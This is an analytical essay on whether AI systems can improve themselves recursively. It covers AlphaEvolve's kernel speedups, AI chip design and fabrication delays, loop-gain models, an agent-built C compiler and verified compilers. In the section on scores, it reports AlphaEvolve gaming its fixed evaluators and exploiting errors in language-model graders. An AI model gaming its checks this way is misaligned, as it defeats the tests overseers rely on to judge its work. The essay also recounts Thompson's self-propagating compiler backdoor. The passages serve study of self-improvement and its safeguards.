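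None of the 2026 reports updates the figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% cut is still the best measurement of how much AlphaEvolve has helped build its own successor.

### What a 1% cut returns

A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. If that saving cut total training time by 1%, the kernel originally took up about 0.01/0.187 = 5.3% of the total. Reducing its running time to zero would therefore have shortened training by only about 5.3%.

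Now suppose Google reinvests the saved time. The same chips can do 1/0.99 as much training in the original time, or about 1% more. To estimate the effect on the next round, we need three assumptions:

- Google spends all the extra training on a better Gemini for AlphaEvolve to use.
- With 1% more training behind its model, AlphaEvolve finds 1% more improvement.
- Without the extra training, the next search would have found another 1% cut, so improvements have not become harder to find.

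The reinvestment then adds 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, to the next round. The loop gain is 0.01, and the total effect of the original cut approaches

1% + 0.01% + 0.0001% + … = 1% / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.0101%.

For a loop gain of 1, the extra 1% of training would have to double what the next search finds.

The second assumption is the least certain. On one mathematical problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap language model with one that cost 15 times as much per unit of text read and 30 times as much per unit written. The cheap model needed only about twice as many calls to get comparable results, which suggests that a small improvement in the model would barely affect an easy search. On a harder problem, though, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions, so a better model may sometimes matter much more.

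The calculation also leaves out benefits outside AlphaEvolve. A better Gemini helps everyone at Google who uses it for research, and the engineers who no longer spend months on a kernel can work on something else. These benefits could easily exceed 0.01%. The figure covers only the effect of AlphaEvolve's training gain on its own search, a small part of AI research at Google.

It also helps to compare the cut with the usual pace of progress. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an estimate that it triples every year. If we count saved time as saved compute, a 1% cut is worth

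ln(1/0.99) / ln(3) × 365 ≈ 3.3 days

of normal progress. Someone who wanted to maintain the trend with 1% cuts alone would need about 109 of them a year. Novikov and colleagues themselves call the gains "moderate" and say that each round of feedback takes months.

### A different loop from a compiler's

Although the return is small, it affects the system that proposes the next change. When AlphaEvolve shortens Gemini's training, Google can use the saving to train a better Gemini, which then proposes AlphaEvolve's next changes. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models, so a better Gemini should propose better changes. GCC has no such feedback, because compiling itself into a faster program doesn't make its programmers better at thinking of new optimizations.

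In Yudkowsky's terms, work on an ordinary programming problem has reached the cognitive level, so the constant-brains explanation doesn't fit this loop. On the assumptions above, though, the loop's gain is still far below 1.

A defender of the explanation could reply that a faster kernel doesn't change Gemini's reasoning, since it only makes the same training cheaper. People still decide what to do with the saving. Novikov and colleagues suggest a more direct route, training the next Gemini to reproduce the results the current one achieves with AlphaEvolve's help. The next search would then start with a more capable model, and the loop gain could be much higher than 0.01.

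### Growth spurts

A loop can also weaken after a strong start. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of model training than with others, which could produce "growth spurts", periods of faster progress that don't last.

One cause is that the chip's peak speed limits the possible gains. A kernel that already runs at 50% of that peak can become at most twice as fast. Suppose Gemini's kernel started at 50%. Doubling its speed would halve its 5.3% share of training time, saving about 2.7%. AlphaEvolve has already saved 1%, so further work on this kernel could save at most another 1.7%.

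People can also limit how good the result gets by restricting what the search may change. Chen and colleagues first let Magellan write a compiler rule using 38 measurements that people had chosen. The rule improved quickly, then stalled with programs 4.27% smaller than those from LLVM's standard rule. When Magellan could use any information in the compiler, the rule improved more slowly at first but reached 5.23%.

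The other cause is that the parts AI can't improve come to dominate the total. Suppose training has two necessary parts, whose efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, and AI can improve only the second. Their costs add up, so the overall efficiency A satisfies

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If each part starts with half the cost, repeated doublings of the second part's efficiency have the following effect.

| Efficiency of the part AI improves | Total cost | That part's share of the cost |
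|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 100 | 50% |
| 2 times | 75 | 33% |
| 4 times | 62.5 | 20% |
| 8 times | 56.25 | 11% |
| Unlimited | 50 | 0% |

The first doubling saves 25 units and the third saves only 6.25. In this model, the last column is also the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the part AI improves. At the start, a 1% improvement in that part raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, but after three doublings it raises it by only 0.11%. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so this change alone would reduce the loop's strength by more than three-quarters, and overall progress could slow even while AI kept getting better at its own part.

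A new spurt can begin if AI learns to improve the other part. Evidence suggests that AI training as a whole has plenty of room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the cost of matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. Faster kernels alone could not have produced a fall that large. But they expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model, where a proper check requires a lot of training.

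### What a score leaves out

Novikov and colleagues call the need for an automatic evaluator AlphaEvolve's main limitation. This need rules out work that depends on experiments by hand, and the computing time required for evaluation limits much of the rest. AlphaEvolve can spend roughly 100 hours of computing on testing one candidate. At that rate, a search through 1,000 candidates takes 100,000 hours. Timing a kernel takes far less, but nobody could train a thousand full-sized versions of Gemini to compare a thousand designs.

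Researchers can test designs on small models instead, but then the score is only a proxy for how well a design works in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods for the first stage of training cut compute needs by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. A search that tested only small models could therefore undervalue some of the best ideas. Magellan has the same trade-off, since it can replace slow tests of real programs with faster, less accurate estimates.

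A score must also reward partial progress. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for arrangements of cylinders in which every pair touches. Counting only the touching pairs would score a near miss no better than a bad arrangement. Using the distances between cylinders as the basis for the score guided AlphaEvolve to good arrangements faster.

Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve also exploit loopholes in the evaluators, much as EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine did. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only a finite number of points, a candidate can get a high score by going negative between them. Because the evaluator stays fixed during the search, a longer search is more likely to find such a loophole.

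At Google, engineers reduced this danger by keeping correctness separate from the score. A bad tiling rule could slow matrix multiplication but couldn't change the answer. The scheduling formula could rank only machines that the existing scheduler had already approved. For the attention calculation, AlphaEvolve edited the code itself, so the system compared the new code's results with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. These precautions work well for speeding up an existing calculation, but they are less useful when the aim is a model that reasons better, because no trusted older version already gives the right answers.

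### Who writes the scores

A fixed evaluator limits a single search, but people can keep writing evaluators for new problems. Novikov and colleagues predicted that AlphaEvolve's successes would encourage people to write more, and the set of problems with automatic scores has grown quickly.

Mathematicians were among the first to extend AlphaEvolve to new problems. Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, prepared 67 problems, typically in no more than a few hours each. In July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers, who supply their own starting programs and evaluators. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists users including the chemical company BASF and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where researchers test code directly on the Frontier supercomputer.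 The retailer Coolblue wrote a score for sales forecasts that combines accuracy over 7 and 28 days and adds a strict penalty for predicting too little demand. Its staff had to decide how bad an empty shelf is compared with an overfull warehouse, which AlphaEvolve could not have learned from the sales figures alone.

Proof checkers further extend the range of problems that can be scored automatically, because they can verify some results that tests can't. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) used one to check algorithms for quantum computers and released its problem specifications for others to build on.

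The search software is no longer scarce. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Designing a good automatic score is harder. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Other fields probably require more than the few hours the mathematicians spent, since a mathematical problem usually comes with an exact statement of what counts as an answer.

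Even in mathematics, human knowledge made a large difference. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small sets of points with a certain geometric property, and its first results were much worse than the best known. When they told it only what size was possible, it immediately found better sets and eventually matched the record.

The reply to the fixed-evaluator objection is therefore right that the limit can move, but so far it has moved mostly through human work. Dmitrii Batkovich, an engineering director at the software company JetBrains, told Google that with AlphaEvolve "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". If each new score leads to a spurt of progress that then fades, the long-run pace depends on how fast people can write good scores.

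AI could take over some of that work too. AlphaEvolve can already use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as a program's simplicity. But language models make mistakes, and when Georgiev and colleagues used cheap models as part of an evaluator, AlphaEvolve learned to exploit the models' errors.

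## AI chip design and the wait for manufacture

Google could use AlphaEvolve's faster kernel as soon as engineers had checked it, but a better chip design still has to be manufactured. AlphaChip, an earlier Google system, arranges parts of the TPUs on which Google trains Gemini, and chips built with its layouts have been installed in data centres.

### How AlphaChip arranges a chip

After logic synthesis turns a design into gates, engineers decide where each piece goes on the silicon, a step called placement. The largest pieces, called macros, are mostly memory. One section of a chip, called a block, can have hundreds of macros and millions of smaller standard cells, which contain the gates. A poor arrangement needs long wires, which slow the chip and use more power, or sends more wires through one spot than will fit.

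Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design*, used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to place the macros. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. The network puts macros on a grid one at a time, then an older method fills in the standard cells. The reward comes only when the whole block is complete.

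To judge a layout properly, engineers have to route every wire with professional software and measure the result, which can take hours or days. Training needs many thousands of layouts, so the team used a quicker estimate, or proxy cost:

cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density,

where λ and γ set how much the second and third terms count. To estimate the wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each group of connected pieces and adds its width to its height. If three connected pieces sit at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. Congestion measures how crowded the busiest routes for wires are, and density measures how tightly the pieces are packed.

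After training on earlier blocks, the network could place a new one in under six hours, a job that took engineers weeks or months. *How AlphaChip Transformed Computer Chip Design* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2024), an update on the work, reported that the network had placed 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. The wiring in its layouts was respectively 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in the human team's.

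### The dispute over the baselines

Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip was better than existing software. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the parts missing from Google's public code and tested the method on open designs. Simulated annealing, a random search like STOKE's, generally reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip, and a commercial program from Cadence usually produced better finished layouts. A low proxy cost was also a poor guide to the quality of the finished layout.

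Igor Markov, who works for Cadence's competitor Synopsys, went further in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He argued that the 2021 paper left out too much for anyone to reproduce its results, and that older methods did better in less time.

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean objected that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues had not trained the network on other blocks first, had used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many graphics processors, and had stopped training too early.

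The point about pre-training is serious because learning from earlier blocks was the method's main advantage. But Google did not release a pre-trained network until 2024, and the company's best evidence comes from TPU blocks that outsiders can't examine. The manufactured chips show that AlphaChip's layouts were good enough to use, but not whether another program would have done as well.

The outcome of this dispute probably matters little for the feedback loop. Suppose placement takes 3 months of a 38-month cycle from first design to installed chips. Doing it instantly would shorten the cycle by only about 8%. The layouts may also improve the chips, but a few percent less wiring in some blocks probably has a small effect on how fast a TPU trains Gemini.

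### From layouts to whole chips

In 2026 AI does much more of the design. Goldie and Mirhoseini have founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to use AI to design better chips for AI. According to 海外独角兽's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the industry, investors valued the company at $4 billion after its first major funding round. The analysis adds that Ricursive may have trouble getting real chip designs, because most are inside chip companies, which may see it as a competitor and refuse to share them.

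Ricursive Intelligence has not yet published results for a chip. Its *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a version of the language model behind its design platform. The company trained this version from scratch on Nvidia hardware for $32 million. In tests on a smaller model, changes to the training recipe cut the computing power needed to reach a given performance on code by a factor of up to 16. So the first large gain Ricursive has reported came from better software on another company's chips.

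In June 2026 OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running finished language models, and credited OpenAI's models with helping to get it from design to production in nine months. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, describes this as half the usual development time. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, give about 16 months, but they count from the first hires to tape-out. They also found that on several open models Jalapeño outperformed every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test, despite the short development time.

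Nobody has published how much of the time saving came from AI and how much from an experienced team and partner. OpenAI added in November that the models had optimized circuits that went into Jalapeño. It said it had also used them to improve processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard, and to design one from a written specification.

The start-up Architect Labs automated even more of the work. Two people wrote the specification for an AI chip named Redwood, and the company's system designed and checked the chip in under two weeks. The Chinese trade report *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* (半导体行业观察) adds that the tests exercised more than 95% of the code and functions in every block. The system can usually redesign and recheck the hardware within 48 hours of a change to the specification, except for runs on the whole chip, which have to wait for the electronic design automation software.

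However, Redwood has not yet been manufactured as a chip. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture. Its advantage over Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, 1.75 times the throughput at roughly half the power, is a projection of how it would perform if Samsung manufactured it. An FPGA lets designers improve hardware almost as quickly as software because they don't have to wait for manufacture, but it runs a given design much more slowly than a purpose-built chip would. Redwood runs at 250 megahertz on its FPGA.

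### From tape-out to data centre

A chip design cycle traditionally takes 18 to 24 months, according to 海外独角兽. Much of that time goes into functional verification, or checking that a design meets its specification. Earlier surveys by the Wilson Research Group found that verification took somewhat more than half of project time.

Even so, errors get through. In the group's 2024 survey, which Harry Foster reported for the software company Siemens, only 14% of chip projects got a usable chip from their first manufactured version, down from 24% two years earlier. The rest needed at least one more version, or respin. A respin can be quicker than the first attempt if it changes only the wiring, because factories can set aside partly finished wafers for it. Fixing an error in the transistors means starting again with new wafers.

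In a 2021 article for the Semiconductor Industry Association, Falan Yinug gave typical times for the next stages. A factory takes about 12 weeks to process a wafer, or 14 to 20 weeks with advanced methods. Packaging and testing take about another 6 weeks.

Installing the chips usually takes longer than making the first ones. When OpenAI and Broadcom announced their partnership in October 2025, they planned to start installing equipment in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov similarly expects a large Nvidia system due in 2027 to be mostly in place only in 2029.

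From these figures we can work out how much faster design could speed up the whole cycle. If design takes a share d of the cycle, then doing it instantly leaves 1 − d of the original time, so the greatest possible speedup is

1 / (1 − d).

The table includes 17 weeks in the factory and 6 weeks for packaging and testing, a total of 5.3 months. It also includes an assumed 12 months to install most of the chips, which is shorter than either plan above. The two design times are the middle of the traditional range and OpenAI's nine months.

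| End of the cycle | Design and verification | Wait afterwards | Design's share, d | Greatest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First packaged chips | 21 months | 5.3 months | 80% | 5.0 times |
| First packaged chips | 9 months | 5.3 months | 63% | 2.7 times |
| Most chips installed | 21 months | 17.3 months | 55% | 2.2 times |
| Most chips installed | 9 months | 17.3 months | 34% | 1.5 times |

For a company that already designs chips in nine months, even a perfect AI designer could make the full cycle only about 50% faster. Companies start the next design before installing chips from the last one, so new chips can appear more often than once per cycle. But an AI can't run on a chip that hasn't been made, so each design still helps only after the full wait.

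Better verification could raise the speedup above the limits in the table, because it also shortens the wait for manufacture. Suppose a chip that takes 21 months to design needs one respin that repeats the whole 5.3 months of manufacture. The full cycle then takes 43.6 months. An AI that designed the chip instantly and without errors would cut that to 17.3 months, a speedup of 2.5 times instead of 2.2.

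### What could shorten the wait

Chip designers, whether people or programs, can do little to shorten these delays after tape-out. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, in which machines lay down thin films, print patterns, etch them and heat the result. Physics and chemistry limit how fast each step can go, and engineers have to test any quicker recipe on real wafers.

Queues are easier to shorten because doing so requires no new physics. Factories keep their machines busy because some cost more than $100 million, so wafers spend much of their time waiting. AI could schedule the work better or predict breakdowns. A company in a hurry could also pay for spare machines or for priority over other customers' wafers.

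Adding capacity requires construction. In *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), John VerWey found that chip factories built over the previous three decades took an average of about 680 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Data centres also need buildings, cooling and a supply of electricity. Robots might eventually do more of this work, but they would have to be built first, and concrete would still need time to set.

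The wait for manufacture would hold back an AI that had redesigned its own mind just as it holds back a team of engineers. It therefore has little to do with whether earlier bootstrapping loops left the designers' brains unchanged.

### Delay and gain

A self-improvement loop can keep going even when each round involves a long wait. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) separates how strongly an improvement feeds back from how long that takes.

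He starts with a small improvement in an AI's ability to do research. Let a be the increase in research productivity it could bring, and χ the fraction, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, training and deployment. The improvement also uses up some of the easier discoveries, which makes further progress harder at a rate σ. The balance is

R = χa / σ.

R is a form of loop gain that accounts for research getting harder, and it has the same threshold of 1. Its formula does not include τ, the length of a round, so a chip loop with a three-year round could have the same R as a software loop with a six-month round.

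The delay does limit the speed. If R is 1.5, an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every τ years, which corresponds to a growth rate of

ln(R) / τ.

Adding researchers or computers can bring the loop closer to this rate but not past it. An extra gain takes at least τ × ln(2) / ln(R) to double.

| R | Six-month round | Three-year round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.6 years | 21.8 years |
| 1.5 | 10 months | 5.1 years |
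| 2 | 6 months | 3 years |

On these figures, a software loop with an R of only 1.1 can grow faster than a chip loop with an R of 1.5. Burtsev does not expect R to stay above 1 while researchers keep to one approach. As they near its limit, progress becomes so hard that R falls towards zero. A breakthrough can then start another period of growth.

A loop can also speed up progress without ever amplifying itself. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R stays below 1 throughout, yet AI reaches superintelligence after 74 years instead of 96. He chose the numbers mainly to illustrate the mathematics, and nobody has measured R for a real laboratory or chip company. But his model does show why you can't tell from the speed of progress alone whether a loop is amplifying itself.

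It also applies to delays that people choose. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Such a pause lengthens τ without changing R. For example, adding two weeks to every 26-week round would lower the maximum growth rate by about 7%.

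### Improving software on the chips already installed

An AI doesn't have to wait for new chips if it can find better ways to use existing ones. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence that this route is already important. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a discussion of how AI companies could agree to limit the pace of development, he attributes the growth in model capabilities in recent years mainly to algorithmic progress.

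According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thinks a company might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single training run. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, cautions that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more.

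A run of that size doesn't take long on current equipment. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Ricursive reports using 40% of its chips' peak speed when it trained its own model. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would finish in

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. A factory takes several times as long to turn a finished design into its first packaged chips.

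Some gains did not need a better base model. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and the pretraining loss measures the error in those predictions. In Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Reinforcement learning after pretraining probably accounts for much of this rise. The score of Anthropic's best unreleased model rose from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November, in less time than an advanced chip may need for fabrication and packaging.

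*From AGI to ASI* estimates that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3 to 6. Multiplying the three gives the growth in effective compute, which counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were more hardware. The table shows how long a tenfold increase in effective compute takes if some of this growth stops.

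| What continues | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | Algorithms improve 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 11 months | 9 months |
| More spending and better algorithms, but no better chips | 14 months | 10 months |
| Better algorithms only, on the chips already installed | 25 months | 15 months |

If chips stopped improving, a tenfold increase would take only one to three months longer. Better chip design is therefore the least important of the three factors at present. But the last row assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate on a fixed stock of chips, which may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* raises the question of whether past algorithmic progress would have been slower if fewer data centres had been built.

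Ricursive's tests suggest that the computing power needed to test ideas, as distinct from training the final model, may limit progress in software too. A change to the design of the company's model looked good in small versions but brought no improvement at four billion parameters, so the company dropped it. Researchers with too little computing power to run the larger test could have kept it.

Kaplan himself describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers use it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's budget supports his view. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million,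 or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Some of the rest goes into serving customers, so we can't tell from the total how much compute research needs. But a company can clearly need many chips even if its training run is small.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, expects progress may speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. If so, the software loop could run many times before a single chip reaches the data centre.

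AI self-improvement could still run short of hardware later. In an example by Burtsev, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AI at roughly the human level, and the supply grows by 28% a year. Software progress alone would take 11.8 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the world starts with twice the computing power that the human-level system needs, the supply has to grow fiftyfold, which takes 15.6 years, so hardware adds almost four years. Recent growth has been much faster, about 3.75 times a year if we multiply the gains from better chips by the growth in spending. At that rate, the fiftyfold expansion would take only three years, and hardware would cause no delay.

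## An AI-written compiler and the cost of checking

Much of the work in chip design is checking, and the same can be true of software. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes an experiment from early 2026 in which AI agents wrote a compiler with little supervision. Carlini put most of his own effort into tests and other feedback, because agents with a faulty test would "solve the wrong problem".

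### What the agents built

Carlini asked 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, to write a C compiler from scratch in Rust. He specified parts of the design but not how to carry them out, and the agents had no internet access. No agent directed the others. When an agent finished a task, it picked another and claimed it by adding a small file to the shared code.

The AI-written compiler's 100,000 lines of code took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions to produce and cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three families of processor, as well as widely used programs such as the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

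The compiler still could not replace GCC. It failed to compile some projects, and the programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Carlini's demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, because Claude's own versions had bugs. The compiler also relies on GCC to generate code for the 16-bit mode in which a PC starts Linux, because the agents' code came to more than 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32.

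Carlini had tried the same project on earlier models. Opus 4.5 was the first to write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 got much further, but eventually its new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked. These were the limits in February 2026, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

The experiment is useful as evidence of what the agents needed to keep making progress without a person to correct them, but it was not a round of self-improvement. The compiler translates C but is written in Rust, so it can't compile itself, and Claude would gain nothing from running on the slower code it produces.

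### GCC as an oracle

At first the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests, so each could work on a different one. Compiling Linux was a single huge test, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. As a result, 16 agents achieved little more than one agent would have.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle, a trusted source of right answers. A new test program compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If Linux then worked, the bug was not in the files compiled by Claude's compiler. If it failed, the test program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. Different random choices led the agents to different bugs.

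This kind of search is fast. If one file in 1,024 causes a failure and each trial halves the number of suspects, ten trials find it. Failures that depend on two particular files are harder to find, because when Claude's compiler handles a random tenth of the files, it gets any one file 10% of the time but a given pair only about 1% of the time. Carlini had to add a separate method for finding such pairs.

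All this depended on earlier human work. C has test suites and several good compilers because people have used it for decades, and a new language has neither. The investment firm Paradigm faced a similar problem with Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. According to Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, Solidity's only formal specification is its existing compiler. Paradigm wrote a mathematical description of the language but expects it still differs from the compiler in ways nobody has noticed, so it set up a challenge that awards points for finding the differences. This kind of comparison treats any bug in the existing compiler as correct behavior.

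A new compiler could match GCC's results on every program and still produce much faster code, though, because an oracle for correctness doesn't limit speed. Carlini's agents could easily measure speed, and he assigned one of them to improve it, but the compiled code stayed slow.

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, reviewed the compiler. Willison (2026) highlights Lattner's view in *The Claude C Compiler* that AI now automates implementation, which makes design and long-term care of the code more important.

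### Proving a compiler correct

A compiler that passes every test may still mistranslate the next program. A verified compiler comes with a mathematical proof that its output always behaves as the source code says. The best known is CompCert, a C compiler whose developers wrote the proof in Rocq. Rocq is a proof assistant, which lets people write proofs precisely enough for software to check every step.

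Such proofs have usually taken experts a long time. Paraskevopoulou (2026) recalls in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* that people spent several months proving one stage of CertiCoq, another verified compiler. Claude Opus 4.6 then proved a closely related stage in about 96 hours under human guidance. Its proof was 7,800 lines long, compared with 5,300 for the human proof.

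*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a larger project in which one expert directed AI agents to move CompCert from Rocq to Lean, a newer proof assistant, in about six weeks. The expert gave technical direction in only three of 1,071 interactions with the agents, and nearly 89% concerned workflow and coordination. Agents then reduced running times on a set of small tests while keeping the proof that the whole compiler is correct.

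Both projects started from a finished human proof, which makes the work much easier. Ilya Sergey's proof about a safety check in the programming language Move may be a better guide to new work. The Lean project (2026) reports that the proof took 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but new proof strategies still required human insight. Agents can do nearly everything when the job is small enough. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, describes how ten agents built a small language with five proved compiler optimizations in a weekend, without him writing any of the code.

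*Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) compares proving an optimization correct for all programs with credible compilation, a lighter method in which the compiler justifies each translation as it makes it. Coding agents took much longer to develop the fully proved optimizations. They also had to update the proofs whenever they changed an algorithm or the way it stored data. A self-improving compiler would keep making such changes, so it would have to keep updating its proofs.

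### Chlipala's self-improving compiler

In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala proposes such a compiler as a test case for AI safety. His argument applies a compiler's proof of correctness to the compiler itself. If C is a verified compiler with source code S, the proof guarantees that the compiled program C(P) behaves like P for every program P, so C(S) behaves like S. Since S describes a correct compiler, C(S) is a correct compiler, and the same argument applies when it compiles S again. By induction, the compiler stays correct after any number of rounds.

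That guarantee is valuable in a long loop. If each round had a 1% chance of introducing an error that tests missed, the chance of at least one such error in 100 rounds would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

But the induction covers only repeated compilation of the same source, and an ordinary compiler stops improving after one round. Chlipala therefore wants a compiler that searches through very many possible programs in parallel. A faster copy could then search further, which is the exception Yudkowsky noticed in 2008. The proof would cover whatever the search found, but it wouldn't make the search more productive, so the loop gain could still be far below 1. To improve the search method, someone would have to change S and prove the new version correct.

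Unlike CakeML, another verified compiler, CompCert can't compile itself, because it translates C and its developers wrote it in Rocq's own language.

Chlipala also explains how a compiler could pass on something its source code doesn't contain. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to one program, and adds the same trick to any new copy of the compiler. Its author can then delete the trick from the source, but every later copy will still have it. GCC's three-stage comparison would miss this because stages 2 and 3 would both contain the trick and therefore match.

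A proof also doesn't cover anything its statement leaves out. Chlipala imagines an email server whose specification lets it list messages in any order. It could meet that specification and still reveal the contents of the boss's inbox through the order it chose or the time it took to reply. He suggests defining a set of behaviours that are each known to be safe and letting the system choose among them only once. For an AI that designs its successor, though, someone would first have to define that set.

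### New training methods and research directions

Suppose a researcher proposes a training method to make a model reason better. The previous model can't serve as an oracle for checking the new one, since the new one is meant to surpass it. A proof could show that the training code does the calculation the researcher intended. But nobody has a formal definition of good reasoning, so no proof can yet show that the method produces it.

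The remaining option is to train a model and measure the result. At the price used earlier, one run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, as much as 7,000 of Carlini's compilers. Smaller runs cost less, but their results can be misleading, as Ricursive Intelligence found.

Measuring a small gain also takes a lot of testing. If the old model solves 50% of tasks and the new one 51%, and each attempts a different set of n tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n). For the gain to be twice that error, n has to be 20,000. Giving both models the same tasks lowers that number, but the usual benchmarks of a few hundred tasks are still too small.

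| Way of checking | What it needs first | Example of the cost | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests against an oracle | A trusted older system | Part of Carlini's $20,000, plus his own time | Correct on the cases tried |
| Proof | An exact statement of what "correct" means | 96 hours for one stage of a compiler | Correct for every input the statement covers |
| Long experiment | A measure of success | $140 million for one large training run | Worked once, at that scale |

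Choosing a research direction is harder still. The outcome may take years to appear, and usually nobody pursues the rejected alternative far enough to compare the two. If a direction fails, the idea may have been wrong, or the researchers may have carried it out badly or started too early.

Chen and colleagues, in their July 2026 survey of research on self-improvement, distinguish judging a proposed direction from thinking of one. The ability to judge is partly testable. They cite a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals, taken from papers submitted to a conference, with reviewers' ratings of how sound the work was. Twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about the proposals. But the benchmark compares the models with reviewers' opinions, and reviewers can be wrong about what will matter in ten years.

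The second has no list of right answers. A system's scores can be accurate and keep rising while it works on a question that is no longer worth answering, and the scores will not show this.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

A fixed evaluator does not have to hold back a system that keeps getting more capable. The best example comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to get through it.

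The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one checker accepted the full proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. An older, independently written checker took about 28 minutes on 80 threads.
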